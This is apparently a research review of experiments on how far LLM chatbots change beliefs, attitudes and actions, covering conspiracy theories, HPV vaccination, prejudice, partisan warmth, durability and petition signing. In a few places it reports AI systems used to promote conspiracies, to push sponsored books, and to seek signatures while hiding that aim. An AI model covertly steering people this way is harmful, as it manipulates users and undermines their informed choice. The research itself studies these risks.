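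Weaker results from other trials may also lower the average. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports a trial of 789 Americans recruited in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attack was staged, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. A five-turn conversation with a chatbot reduced such beliefs by 0.38 SD compared with an unrelated chat or a static fact sheet. The chatbot rebutted claims and also encouraged critical thinking and caution, which makes sense when few facts are available.

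The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the same procedure, a fact-based conversation, also reduced these older, prejudiced beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that the same ability can do harm.

In the first experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested whether people had stopped believing the conspiracy theory or only a piece of evidence for it. They left the evidence out of some of the statements people rated, because ratings of statements that included it could fall even if people still believed the theory. Belief in those statements fell by 13.3 points, at least as much as the 10.9 points with the usual wording. Asking people to rate the theory before they explained their evidence made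 no detectable difference.

Having a full conversation mattered far less than presenting evidence. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, a single message that answered the person's stated reasons reduced belief by 10.3 points relative to controls, or 79% of the effect of the full conversation. The difference between the message and the conversation could be due to chance. When GPT-4 left out the evidence, it lowered belief by only 3.8 points, some of which may be ordinary drift.

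### Vaccines

Experiments on conspiracy beliefs usually compare the chatbot with a chat about an unrelated topic. This comparison doesn't show whether the chatbot works better than an existing leaflet, which is what a doctor or health agency needs to know.

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the vaccine against human papillomavirus, which causes nearly all cervical cancers. The researchers recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose child was, or might have been, unvaccinated. On average, the parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

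About a week later, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to receive nothing, read their government's information for at least three minutes, or talk with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The chatbot was given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. It wrote in its usual style to half of the chatbot group and in messages of no more than three sentences to the other half.

| Treatment | Approximate length (words) | Immediate effect on intention to vaccinate (SD) |
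|---|---|---|
| Government health information | 590 to 680 | 0.53 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 821 | 0.48 |
| Chatbot, short replies | 373 | 0.33 |

The chatbot clearly did better than no information, but it did not clearly do better than the government leaflets. Given the margins of error, the chatbot in its usual style could be anywhere from about 0.1 SD better than the leaflets to 0.2 SD worse. More parents also dropped out of the chatbot groups. In each, 33 or 39 parents began the survey but did not finish the conversation and the question about their intentions, compared with 9 dropouts in the leaflet group.

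A leaflet may have done well here because parents share many of the same worries about the vaccine, such as its safety, and a good leaflet covers them. In the climate experiment, people's reservations varied widely, but the consensus message addressed only one issue. Personal replies should be most useful when doubts vary too much for a single text to address, as they do with conspiracy theories.

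*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial in a more realistic setting, with 2,671 parents of girls in 180 middle school classes in China. Parents in a randomly chosen half of the classes could spend two weeks using a chatbot built to answer questions about the HPV vaccine, while the rest had only the usual local vaccination campaigns. Parents asked the chatbot a median of 12 questions, most often about safety and side effects.

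By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the vaccination for their daughters, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these were appointments rather than completed vaccinations. The chatbot also raised scores on a ten-point test of knowledge and rumour detection by 0.70 points. But the shares of parents who were willing to vaccinate or had high confidence in the vaccine did not change significantly more in the chatbot group than in the other.

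More than 70% of the parents were willing at the start, although few had acted. The chatbot may therefore have helped willing parents act rather than winning over opponents. This result is valuable for public health, but it provides little evidence about whether chatbots change minds. The comparison group received no extra information, so a leaflet might have worked too.

### Why these figures do not show a gain over GPT-3

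The 5 pp gap from the GPT-3 climate study isn't a persuasive effect, so comparing it with GPT-5.2's 13.1 pp on conspiracy theories doesn't show that chatbots have become more than twice as persuasive.

Even a controlled result for GPT-3 would be hard to compare if it used a general attitude scale. The GPT-3 climate survey covered three beliefs. Suppose a chatbot raises someone's agreement with one of them, that humans cause climate change, by 12 points on a scale of 0 to 100 but does not affect the other two. An average of the three would rise by only

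12 / 3 = 4 points.

The conversation would look three times as persuasive to a researcher who measured only the belief it addressed.

In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, beliefs that the conversation addressed moved much more than beliefs it didn't. Belief in the theory that people had discussed fell by 16.8 pp relative to controls. Participants also rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before and after the conversation, and their average belief in those fell by only 3.05 points. The wording of the standard questions doesn't explain the smaller drop, because among the 303 people whose own theory closely matched one of the 15, belief in that standard statement fell by 12.0 pp relative to controls.

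Participants' beliefs could also change more in the conspiracy experiments, where they started at around 80 and could fall a long way, than in the GPT-3 study, where most people already agreed with climate science.

The small effects that Czarnek et al. and Hornsey et al. found on general climate attitudes are therefore the best available match for what the GPT-3 study measured. They suggest that newer chatbots have only modest effects, even with the advantage of being told to address people's doubts. But without a controlled result for GPT-3, we can't tell whether newer chatbots do better, because GPT-3's own effect could have been just as large, or zero.

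These experiments also give little support to the GPT-3 study's finding that the least supportive people moved most. Czarnek and colleagues found that initial climate beliefs did not change the chatbot's effect. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, people who began more convinced of their conspiracy theory did not move significantly more or less than others. Unlike the GPT-3 study, both experiments had control groups to rule out regression to the mean.

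### What a fair rerun would need

A fair rerun of the GPT-3 study would randomly assign people to GPT-3, a newer model or a control conversation, and ask them the original attitude questions before and after. It would also keep the original instructions. GPT-3 was not told to persuade, and according to UW–Madison's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change*, the researchers let participants approach the conversation as they wished. Additional groups could talk with each model after it had been told to persuade, to measure the effect of that instruction separately.

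To study the opinion minority, the researchers could identify it with a survey a week or two earlier and then measure attitudes again just before the chat. Most of the regression to the mean would then happen before the conversation began. They would also need many more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, an experiment needs about

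16 / *d*²

people in each. Detecting a 0.1 SD difference between the old and new models takes 1,600 people per group. If attitudes have a spread of 0.8 points on the 1 to 5 scale, that difference is 0.08 points, or 2 pp when rescaled to 0 to 100. Since the opinion minority is a quarter of the sample, detecting the same difference within it takes 6,400 people per group, or 19,200 for the three groups on each topic. The GPT-3 study had 3,290 people for both topics together. Adjusting for people's first answers would reduce these numbers, but less so within the minority, whose first answers are all fairly similar.

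The *Levers* experiments showed that recruiting on this scale is feasible. Getting the old model is harder, because only OpenAI could make text-davinci-001 available again. Costello and colleagues tried GPT-3.5 and two open models in a pilot for *Just the Facts*, but the pilot had only 173 participants, and they excluded it from all their analyses. Researchers could replace text-davinci-001 with an open model of about GPT-3's age and size that had similar training on human-written examples. That would show how much chatbots have improved since GPT-3's time, although the original might have done better or worse than its substitute.

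## How far do newer chatbots move attitudes on race, immigration and other social questions?

The scientific consensus on climate change gives a standard for which way people should move, but there is no such standard for Black Lives Matter. Someone's opinion of the movement depends partly on factual beliefs, such as how often police use force against Black and white people, but also on values, such as how to weigh equality against public order, and on feelings about Black people, protesters and the police. Evidence can correct the factual beliefs but can't settle the rest, and Americans disagree about the facts too. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) cites a 2024 Pew survey in which 80% of Democrats, but only 22% of Republicans, said that white people have advantages in society that Black people lack.

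A persuasive effect on such questions therefore means that people moved towards the side the researchers chose, whether or not that side is closer to the truth. Most of the chatbots below argued for the more liberal side. Whether anyone is entitled to choose that direction is a separate, ethical question.

No chatbot experiment since the GPT-3 study seems to have tested attitudes towards Black Lives Matter or Black Americans. The closest work on ethnic prejudice may be *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan* (Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues, 2024). It involved 128 Pashtuns, Tajiks and Hazaras. The software helped members of these groups talk with each other online and did not itself argue for a position. The best evidence on persuasion concerns attitudes towards immigrants, refugees, transgender people, Jews and political opponents.

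### Immigrants and transgender people

Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, had a language model try deep canvassing, in which the persuader shares personal stories. They randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to talk with it about immigration or to have a similarly structured control conversation about smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice (*d* = −0.12) and increased support for pro-immigration policies (*d* = 0.14).

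The statistic *d* measures the effect in standard deviations (SD). If the data are bell-shaped, a *d* of −0.12 means that a random person from the immigration group would be less prejudiced than a random person from the control group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect.

Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, found effects of similar size on attitudes towards transgender people. In November 2024, they gave 2,877 American adults a questionnaire about their moral values, such as fairness, loyalty and purity. Half then had about six exchanges with GPT-4o, which was told to argue for transgender rights by appealing to the values each person held most strongly. The other half went straight to the final questions.

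The conversation made people 3.9 to 5.2 points warmer towards transgender people on a 0 to 100 scale, depending on the statistical adjustments. It increased agreement with statements about transgender rights, such as legal protection from job discrimination, by 0.09 to 0.13 SD.

These estimates are less reliable than those from the immigration experiment, because 12.2% of the chatbot group quit before the final questions, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If people who disliked the message were more likely to quit, those who stayed would look more supportive even if the conversation had changed nobody's mind. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about who quit, the conversation could have lowered warmth by 2 points.

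GPT-4o also followed its instructions only loosely. In about nine out of ten conversations it relied most on fairness, whatever the participant valued most. People who cared strongly about purity, loyalty or authority, values that conservatives tend to emphasize, changed their attitudes to rights less than others did. Their values may have made them harder to persuade, but GPT-4o may also have used arguments that didn't fit those values.

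### Claims, policies and feelings

In the conspiracy experiments, people's belief in the theory they had discussed fell much more than their belief in other theories. If social attitudes work the same way, a chatbot should change belief in a specific claim most, support for a policy less, and feelings about a whole group least.

The ADL study of antisemitic conspiracy theories included 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to refute the theory for some of them, while others had a control conversation about working from home. The refutation reduced belief by 13.1 points on a 0 to 100 scale relative to the control conversation, about as much as similar conversations reduced belief in ordinary conspiracy theories. Favourability ratings of Jews rose by only 0.95 points, which could be due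 to chance.

However, the refutation raised these ratings by 7.3 points among the 266 people who had viewed Jews unfavourably at the start. Regression to the mean doesn't explain this, because the control group included people with equally low ratings. Since the 266 were 22% of the sample, their gain alone would raise the overall average by about 1.6 points. The actual increase was smaller, so the conversation probably had no effect on the ratings of the other 78%. Many of them already rated Jews favourably despite believing the theory, so refuting it gave them little reason to change their rating.

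*Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,358 people that measured policy views and feelings separately. The chatbots ran on gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. One chatbot corrected misconceptions about refugees, one interviewed people about their views, and one asked them to imagine what refugees feel. A fourth led them through a role-play in which they had to leave home and arrive at a border. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

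The researchers measured three outcomes: *perceptions* (how warm and trustworthy refugees seem), *support* (compassion, moral obligation and willingness to help) and *policy* (proposals on asylum procedures and access to services). The table shows the persuasive effects in the first British experiment, relative to the control conversation.

| Conversation | Perceptions (pp of the scale) | Support (pp, 0 to 100 scale) | Policy (pp, 0 to 100 scale) |
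|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting misconceptions | −0.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Interview | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| Imagining feelings | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Role-play | 3.9 | 9.7 | 5.7 |

None of the changes in perceptions was statistically significant, and Bashardoust and colleagues conclude that perceptions remained stable while support for refugees rose. The data are too imprecise to show that perceptions were stable, because the estimates for perceptions have about twice the standard error of those for policy. For the role-play, the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 9 pp for perceptions and from about 3 to 8 pp for policy, so perceptions may have improved as much as support for policy.

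A second experiment, with 250 people in Kenya, had similar results. The role-play increased support by 12.6 percentage points and policy endorsement by 6.0 points. Perceptions rose by 4.6 points, which could again be due to chance. The third experiment, in Britain, found no sign that perceptions changed. Across the three experiments, the role-play clearly increased compassion and willingness to help, but its effect on perceptions could be zero or a few points.

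In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026), GPT-4o talked with 658 white Americans about Latin American immigrants, presenting the immigrants as fellow Americans, as both American and Latin American, or as culturally separate. The first two versions made people less likely to see the immigrants as a separate group, but none of the versions had a significant direct effect on beliefs about diversity or on helping behaviour.

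### Warmth towards political opponents

Feelings changed much more in experiments on partisan hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), chatbots played a typical member of the opposing party. In one experiment, Democrats posed as policy researchers and spent ten minutes asking a simulated Republican about the environment. Afterwards they rated their warmth towards Republicans at 29.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 17.0 among those who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot and 17.1 among those who had played Space Invaders.

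The Republican conversation group had 198 participants, compared with 244 and 237 in the other groups, possibly because more people dropped out or were excluded. But a later experiment with 1,104 Democrats also measured warmth beforehand and adjusted for it, and a five-minute conversation still raised warmth by 9.8 points, or 0.46 SD.

Part of the reason may be that Democrats had misjudged Republicans. In another experiment, they thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly products, when in fact the average Republican moderately supported them. The simulated Republican was also more extreme than real Republicans, but closer to their actual views than the Democrats' guesses were. People in both parties guessed more accurately after talking with the other side's chatbot, and those whose guesses improved more also became warmer. That experiment had no control group, so some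 of the improvement may have had other causes.

Feelings about a group can therefore change quickly, at least when people dislike it partly because of a mistaken belief and one conversation can correct that belief. The table compares the main outcomes across studies.

| Target of the attitude | Feelings about the group | Support for rights or policies | Belief in a specific claim |
|---|---|---|---|
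| Undocumented immigrants | 0.12 SD | 0.14 SD | – |
| Transgender people | 0.13 to 0.17 SD | 0.09 to 0.13 SD | – |
| Jews | 0.04 SD (not significant) | – | 0.64 SD |
| Refugees (role-play, first British experiment) | 3.9 pp (not significant) | 5.7 pp | – |
| Republicans | 0.46 to 0.59 SD | – | – |

The figure for warmth towards transgender people is based on an assumed standard deviation of about 31 points in the ratings, derived from the standard errors that Crabtree and colleagues report.

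Belief in a specific claim clearly moved more than feelings did in the antisemitism study, the only one here that measured both with a control group. The expected gap between changes in policy support and changes in feelings is much less certain. Policy support moved slightly more than feelings in two studies and slightly less in another, and none of those differences is large compared with its margin of error.

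### Stories and facts

The information chatbots gave explained much of their persuasiveness on ordinary political issues, where deep canvassing worked less well than simply asking the chatbot to persuade. Personal experience seems to matter more for attitudes towards immigrants and refugees. When Costello and colleagues analysed their transcripts, attitudes had changed most in conversations where the chatbot asked about the person's experience with immigrants, the person admitted to having none, and the chatbot then told an immigrant's story. Conversations that only exchanged information did not predict change. However, these types of conversation were not randomly assigned, and people who readily admit to lacking experience may be more open to persuasion anyway.

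In the refugee experiments, researchers randomly assigned people to a role-play or a chat that corrected misconceptions. The role-play increased support by 8.7 percentage points more. It also lasted twelve rounds instead of six, so people spent longer on the subject, but the advantage remained largely the same after the researchers adjusted for time spent chatting.

The British sample leaned slightly left and may have held few misconceptions to correct with facts. In Kenya, correcting misconceptions raised support by 6.9 percentage points and policy endorsement by 6.4 points, and the role-play had about the same effect on policy endorsement. A larger model might also have provided better facts.

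A static leaflet of facts also did fairly well. In the first British experiment, the role-play increased support by 7.5 pp more than the leaflet did, but its advantage on policy was only 2.8 pp and not quite significant. The interview and the conversation about feelings were not significantly better than the leaflet on either outcome.

These results can be reconciled with the conspiracy research, where conversations without evidence had little effect. Unlike a conspiracy theory, reluctance to admit refugees may rest on a fear about national culture or a view of what a country owes to outsiders, neither of which a single fact can refute.

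### Are social issues harder to move?

The effects on prejudice are smaller than those on ordinary policy issues. In the experiments by Hruschka and Appel, for example, GPT-4o-mini moderated people's most extreme policy views by nearly 0.3 SD. The effects on attitudes to immigrants and transgender people were about half as large. But the studies differ in more than topic, so the best comparison comes from a single experiment that covered several topics.

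Chen, Kalla and colleagues ran an experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025 (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025). Each chatbot argued for one of three positions, and the control group watched an unrelated video. Average starting opinions differed between issues, so the table also gives the distance from each average to full agreement with the chatbot.

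| Position the chatbot argued for | Effect (pp, yes/no) | Shift (points, 1 to 5 scale) | Distance to full agreement (points) | Shift as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower college tuition for undocumented immigrants | 20.3 | 0.48 | 2.4 | 20% |
| No increase in the minimum wage | 12.5 | 0.43 | 3.0 | 15% |
| Transgender people may use the restroom matching the gender they live as | 6.0 | 0.21 | 1.8 | 12% |

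Attitudes moved most on immigrant tuition, less on the minimum wage, and least on the third issue, which also concerned a minority group. When Chen and colleagues tested the first two issues again with frontier models later in 2025, attitudes again moved more on immigrant tuition. Attitudes on social issues as a class are therefore no harder to change than those on economic issues.

On the yes/no measure, the chatbot had less than half as much effect on support for the restroom policy as on support for the minimum wage, but after adjusting for starting points, the difference could be due to chance. The chatbot may also have argued this case badly. A one-minute video of a person speaking for the same policy shifted opinion by 0.35 points, or about 20% of the distance, which matches the chatbot's result on tuition. That shift would be unlikely if identity or deep values made opinions on restrooms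 nearly impossible to change.

The choice of outcome probably explains more. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued only for lower tuition for undocumented immigrants. Support for that policy rose by 15.5 pp on the yes/no measure. Support rose less for policies the chatbot had not argued for directly, by 9.7 pp for government help with college costs and by 12.0 pp for giving these immigrants the same college benefits as citizens.

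The same pattern may explain why the deep canvassing chatbot had so little effect on attitudes toward immigration policy. Both chatbots discussed undocumented immigrants, but the tuition study asked about exactly what its chatbot had argued for, while the canvassing experiment asked about a broader set of policies. If answers about tuition had an SD of 1.4 points, the 0.48-point shift in the table would be 0.34 SD, compared with 0.14 SD in the canvassing experiment.

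The GPT-3 study's questions about Black Lives Matter were also broad, covering the movement as a whole. A newer chatbot arguing for the movement might have an effect closer to those on attitudes toward immigrants and transgender people, which were between 0.1 and 0.2 SD. With an SD of 1.2 points on the 1 to 5 scale, that would be 0.12 to 0.24 points, or 3 to 6 points on a 0 to 100 scale. This is a guess based on other topics, and the effect might be much larger if a chatbot argued about one policing policy and people were then asked about that policy.

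### Giving the wanted answer

Someone who has just heard ten minutes of sympathetic talk about refugees can easily guess which answers the researchers hope for, and may give them. Psychologists call this bias a demand effect. It is a particular concern in studies of prejudice, because many people also want to appear tolerant.

A control conversation does not remove this bias. Participants who chatted about smartphones got no hint about which view of immigrants was desirable, so any wish to please affects only the group the chatbot tried to persuade and is counted as part of the persuasive effect. The immigration and transgender experiments both have this weakness.

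The antisemitism study tested whether participants were only giving the approved answer. Instead of having a debate, a third group read a statement calling their belief a dangerous conspiracy theory, which made the approved answer obvious without giving any evidence for it. The debate reduced belief by 9.3 points more than the statement did. The statement therefore accounts for about 3.8 points, or 29%, of the debate's 13.1-point effect, and even some of that may have been a sincere change of mind.

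This comparison could miss some of the pressure to agree. Several polite, detailed replies may make people feel obliged in a way that a single warning doesn't, and accusing them of believing something dangerous may make them defiant. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that most of the reduction in belief was real.

In the refugee experiments, the role-play increased support far more than correcting misconceptions did, even though all the chatbots dealt with the same sympathetic subject. A general wish to please doesn't easily explain this difference, but describing your own flight from home may make an unkind answer feel especially awkward. The third experiment did not ask for attitudes beforehand, so participants could not deliberately move away from an earlier answer. The role-play still left their support 7.7 points higher than the control group's on the 0 to 100 scale. Bashardoust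 and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given socially desirable answers.

Lira Luttges and colleagues tested whether talking to a simulated political opponent made partisans more willing to talk to a real one. The 1,069 participants talked either to the simulated opponent or, in the control group, about cats and dogs. They then chose between spending three minutes talking to a real member of the other party and spending them reflecting on their own death. They had to do what they chose, so saying they would talk to the other side committed them to it. Among those who had talked to the simulated opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of the control group.

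To please a researcher, people are less likely to accept an unpleasant task than to move a slider. But the choice measures willingness to talk, which may come from curiosity or recent practice, so it can't confirm that the whole 10-point rise in warmth was sincere.

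## Do the changes last, and do they alter what people do?

A follow-up survey months later partly checks whether people really changed their minds, because those who adjusted their answers to please a researcher have probably forgotten what they said and have little reason to repeat it. How long a change lasts also matters in practice, since a new opinion that fades within a week will have little influence on an election six months away.

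### What the follow-ups found

Researchers have surveyed people again after intervals of one week to ten months. The table lists the results from shortest interval to longest. Effects in percentage points (pp) are on a 0 to 100 scale unless the row gives another measure.

| Study and outcome | Interval | Effect at first | Effect later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lira Luttges and colleagues, Democrats' warmth towards Republicans | 1 week | 0.39 SD | 0.08 SD | 21% |
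| *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* | 2 weeks | small | none detected | about 0% |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | 2 weeks | 0.11 (proportional change) | 0.13 | over 100% |
| *Levers* experiments, policy attitudes after talking with GPT-4o | 1 month | about 10 pp | about 4 pp | 36–42% |
| *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* | 1 month | substantial | – | 35–40% |
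| Costello and colleagues, belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | 16.8 pp | no detectable change | about 100% |
| Expert persuader study, donations | 4.5 months | AI 21.3 pp, canvassers 6.6 pp of a £1 bonus | neither detectable | – |
| Expert persuader study, policy attitudes after talking with AI | 5–10 months | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 14% |
| Expert persuader study, policy attitudes after talking with a human | 5–10 months | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp (not significant) | 5% |

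All but two of the effects shrank by more than half. One exception was the moral values experiment, where the effect seemed to grow slightly, but only about 50 people took part. The 95% interval for the later figure runs from almost 0 to about 0.25, so the effect could have doubled or nearly vanished.

The conspiracy result is much more precise. Average belief two months after the conversation differed by 0.03 points from its level immediately afterwards, with a 95% interval of about −2.2 to 2.3.

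Because this result is so unusual, recent problems with the study's data matter. *Science*, which published the study, issued a warning in 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset and that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently. The researchers told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

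The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted in September 2026 cover 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, about 4% fewer than before. In their summary, they still report a drop in belief of about 20% that lasts two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. The immediate drop therefore looks reliable, but the evidence that it lasts is weaker because the two-month follow-up covered only the first experiment.

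### Why some changes fade faster

Time alone can't explain these differences, since four fifths of the gain in warmth towards Republicans disappeared in a week, while the change in conspiracy beliefs lasted two months. The ADL also describes the drop in antisemitic conspiracy beliefs as durable. The kind of belief probably matters. Someone who learns what is wrong with the evidence for a conspiracy theory may rarely hear a counterargument, whereas feelings about political opponents develop over years, and Lira Luttges and colleagues presume that the media reinforce them daily.

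But giving people facts about a specific belief doesn't guarantee a lasting change. Czarnek and colleagues did this for doubts about climate change, and more than half of the effect was gone after a month. Evidence can't permanently resolve some of those doubts, such as feeling overwhelmed, because they aren't factual errors.

People whom a chatbot persuades on a policy may also hear opposing arguments later from politicians, newspapers and friends. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The chatbots that argued for a theory increased belief in it, but a later correction reversed the increase. Forgetting would produce a similar decline, though, so researchers can't tell from a follow-up survey alone whether opposing arguments or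 forgetting caused it.

The size of the first effect can make a partial loss look total. Remshard and colleagues report that about 36% of the effect in the Czarnek study remained after a month, while the effect in the Hornsey study had fully decayed after two weeks. The first figure concerns a particular doubt, though, and the second concerns climate skepticism in general. Suppose a chatbot reduces general skepticism by 0.2 SD and 36% of that remains, or 0.072 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting what is left, a study would need about

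16 / 0.072² ≈ 3,100 people per group.

Hornsey's two experiments had 949 and 333 people in total, so an effect that had shrunk only as much as Czarnek's could easily have been too small to detect.

Follow-ups can also mislead if the people who return differ from those who don't. In the first conspiracy experiment, 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When Costello and colleagues assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 percentage points. In the expert study, nearly a third did not return, but return rates were similar whether people had talked with an AI or a human. The AI's lead also remained after statistical adjustments for who returned.

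Changes in attitude seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 36% of an effect survived each month, as in the *Levers* experiments, less than 0.01% (0.36¹⁰) would be left after ten months. The expert study, which also measured policy attitudes among British participants, found 14% left after a median of ten months. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues, but it suggests that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest.

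Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as careless answers or attempts to please the researchers. This is a good argument that the lasting part of the effect was sincere. The part that faded may have been insincere, or people may have changed their minds and then changed them back.

### How a large lead over humans became a small one

In the conversations covered by the expert study's follow-up, AI's immediate lead over human persuaders was

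12.9 − 7.3 = 5.6 pp.

If both effects had shrunk to 14% of their original size, the lead would have shrunk to 14% as well, leaving about 0.8 pp. The human effect shrank more than that, so the later lead was

1.9 − 0.4 = 1.5 pp,

with a 95% interval of 0.5 to 2.4. Dividing the effects instead of subtracting them would give a misleading picture. AI was 1.8 times as persuasive as humans at first and nearly five times as persuasive later, but the human effect had become so small and uncertain that the later ratio means very little.

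AI's effect did not fade faster than a human's. The researchers had thought it might, because AI's long, rapid messages may leave people less time to think of counterarguments. However, they had not planned the follow-up in advance, and the estimates are too imprecise to establish that AI's effect fades more slowly.

More conversations might sustain an effect, but there is little evidence. Velez and colleagues had a chatbot insert arguments about universal basic income into people's ordinary chats for eight weeks. This moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for a single open conversation. Covert hints are much weaker than open arguments, so the result doesn't show what eight open conversations would do. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025), a chatbot kept correcting people's mistaken beliefs over four weeks, but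 they became less accurate on new items without its help.

### Petitions and donations

A change in attitude doesn't have to last if the persuader only needs someone to act once. In their April 2026 paper on political actions, Hackenburg and colleagues describe two experiments, run in September 2025 and March 2026, that tested this with 14,779 British adults, some of whom took part in both.

Each person was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the welfare of pigs. They then talked for about seven minutes with a leading model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4. The model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that aim. A control group talked about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

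Afterwards, people could open a separate website and sign the petition by entering their name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. They also offered people ways to give or raise money.

| Action | Effect, September 2025 | Effect, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
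| Giving part of a cash bonus to the organisation | +4.9 pp of the bonus | – |
| Choosing the organisation over an alternative for money raised or allocated | +11.3 pp | +6.1 pp |
| Clicking a screen to raise money (up to 100 clicks) | +2.3 clicks | – |

The effects on signing are as large as those in many earlier experiments with other methods, including face-to-face canvassing. The effect on clicking, which took more effort than signing, was small and was no longer statistically significant without one petition, about child poverty.

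### Changing minds and prompting action

The researchers then checked whether the chatbots that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. In the first experiment, they compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. It was 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

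These correlations are weak evidence that the two effects are unrelated. With only 15 and 8 points, the 95% intervals run from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.78. The correlations also describe groups rather than individuals. A person who came to support a petition may well have become more likely to sign it, even if the strategy that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures.

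The comparison of strategies is better evidence, because the researchers assigned them at random. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but increased signing by only 16.2 percentage points, the least of the eight strategies. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act increased it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments by 20.6. A prompt that let the model choose from all the strategies increased it most, by 23.7 points. With about 1,000 people per strategy, gaps of two or three points could be due to chance, but the 7.5-point gap between the best and the worst probably is not.

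Conversations from which people said they had learned more also changed attitudes more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but again did not produce more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16).

One reason may be that changing minds and prompting action work on different people. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among existing supporters. Similarly, in the Chinese trial of an HPV vaccine chatbot, bookings rose without a detectable increase in the share of parents willing to vaccinate. A campaign could therefore gain signatures or appointments from a chatbot without persuading any opponents.

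Other experiments also show that changing people's beliefs does not always change their actions. According to ScienceUpFirst, a science communication initiative, a study of 13,000 Americans found that static messages about climate change shifted beliefs but not donations to environmental causes. Czarnek's climate chatbot, however, raised donations to a climate charity more than a message about the scientific consensus did. In Costello and colleagues' experiments on promoting conspiracies, chatbots could raise or lower belief in a theory, but only those arguing against it had much effect on the mock social media posts people wrote afterwards.

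### Donations to Save the Children

The expert persuader study compared an AI with human professionals at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £824,000 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, which is different from giving facts about the issue, the approach that worked least well for petitions.

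After a conversation of about ten minutes, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. AI raised more than the canvassers partly because the share of people who donated was 6.0 points higher, and partly because those who donated gave 12.9 points more of the bonus.

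About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people a new £1 bonus and the same choice. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect, and the difference between them was 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −2.2 to 5.0). The test therefore found no evidence that the conversations created a lasting habit of giving, though the charity still benefited from the first donations.

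People may also stand by an action after learning that a chatbot steered them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a book with a chatbot's help and could keep it or take $1 instead. Some of the chatbots promoted sponsored books. When the researchers revealed this and offered the choice again, the share of those chatbots' users who kept their book fell by only about 5 percentage points. Some of these users had chosen unsponsored books, so the drop may have been larger among those the chatbot had steered.

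### Voting and costly action

None of these experiments measured votes. Signing or donating from a bonus takes a minute or two and happens right after the conversation. People usually vote days or weeks later, when much of the effect on attitudes may have faded, and they hear from both sides in the meantime. The 19.7 pp effect on signing therefore shouldn't be used to predict how many votes a chatbot could change.

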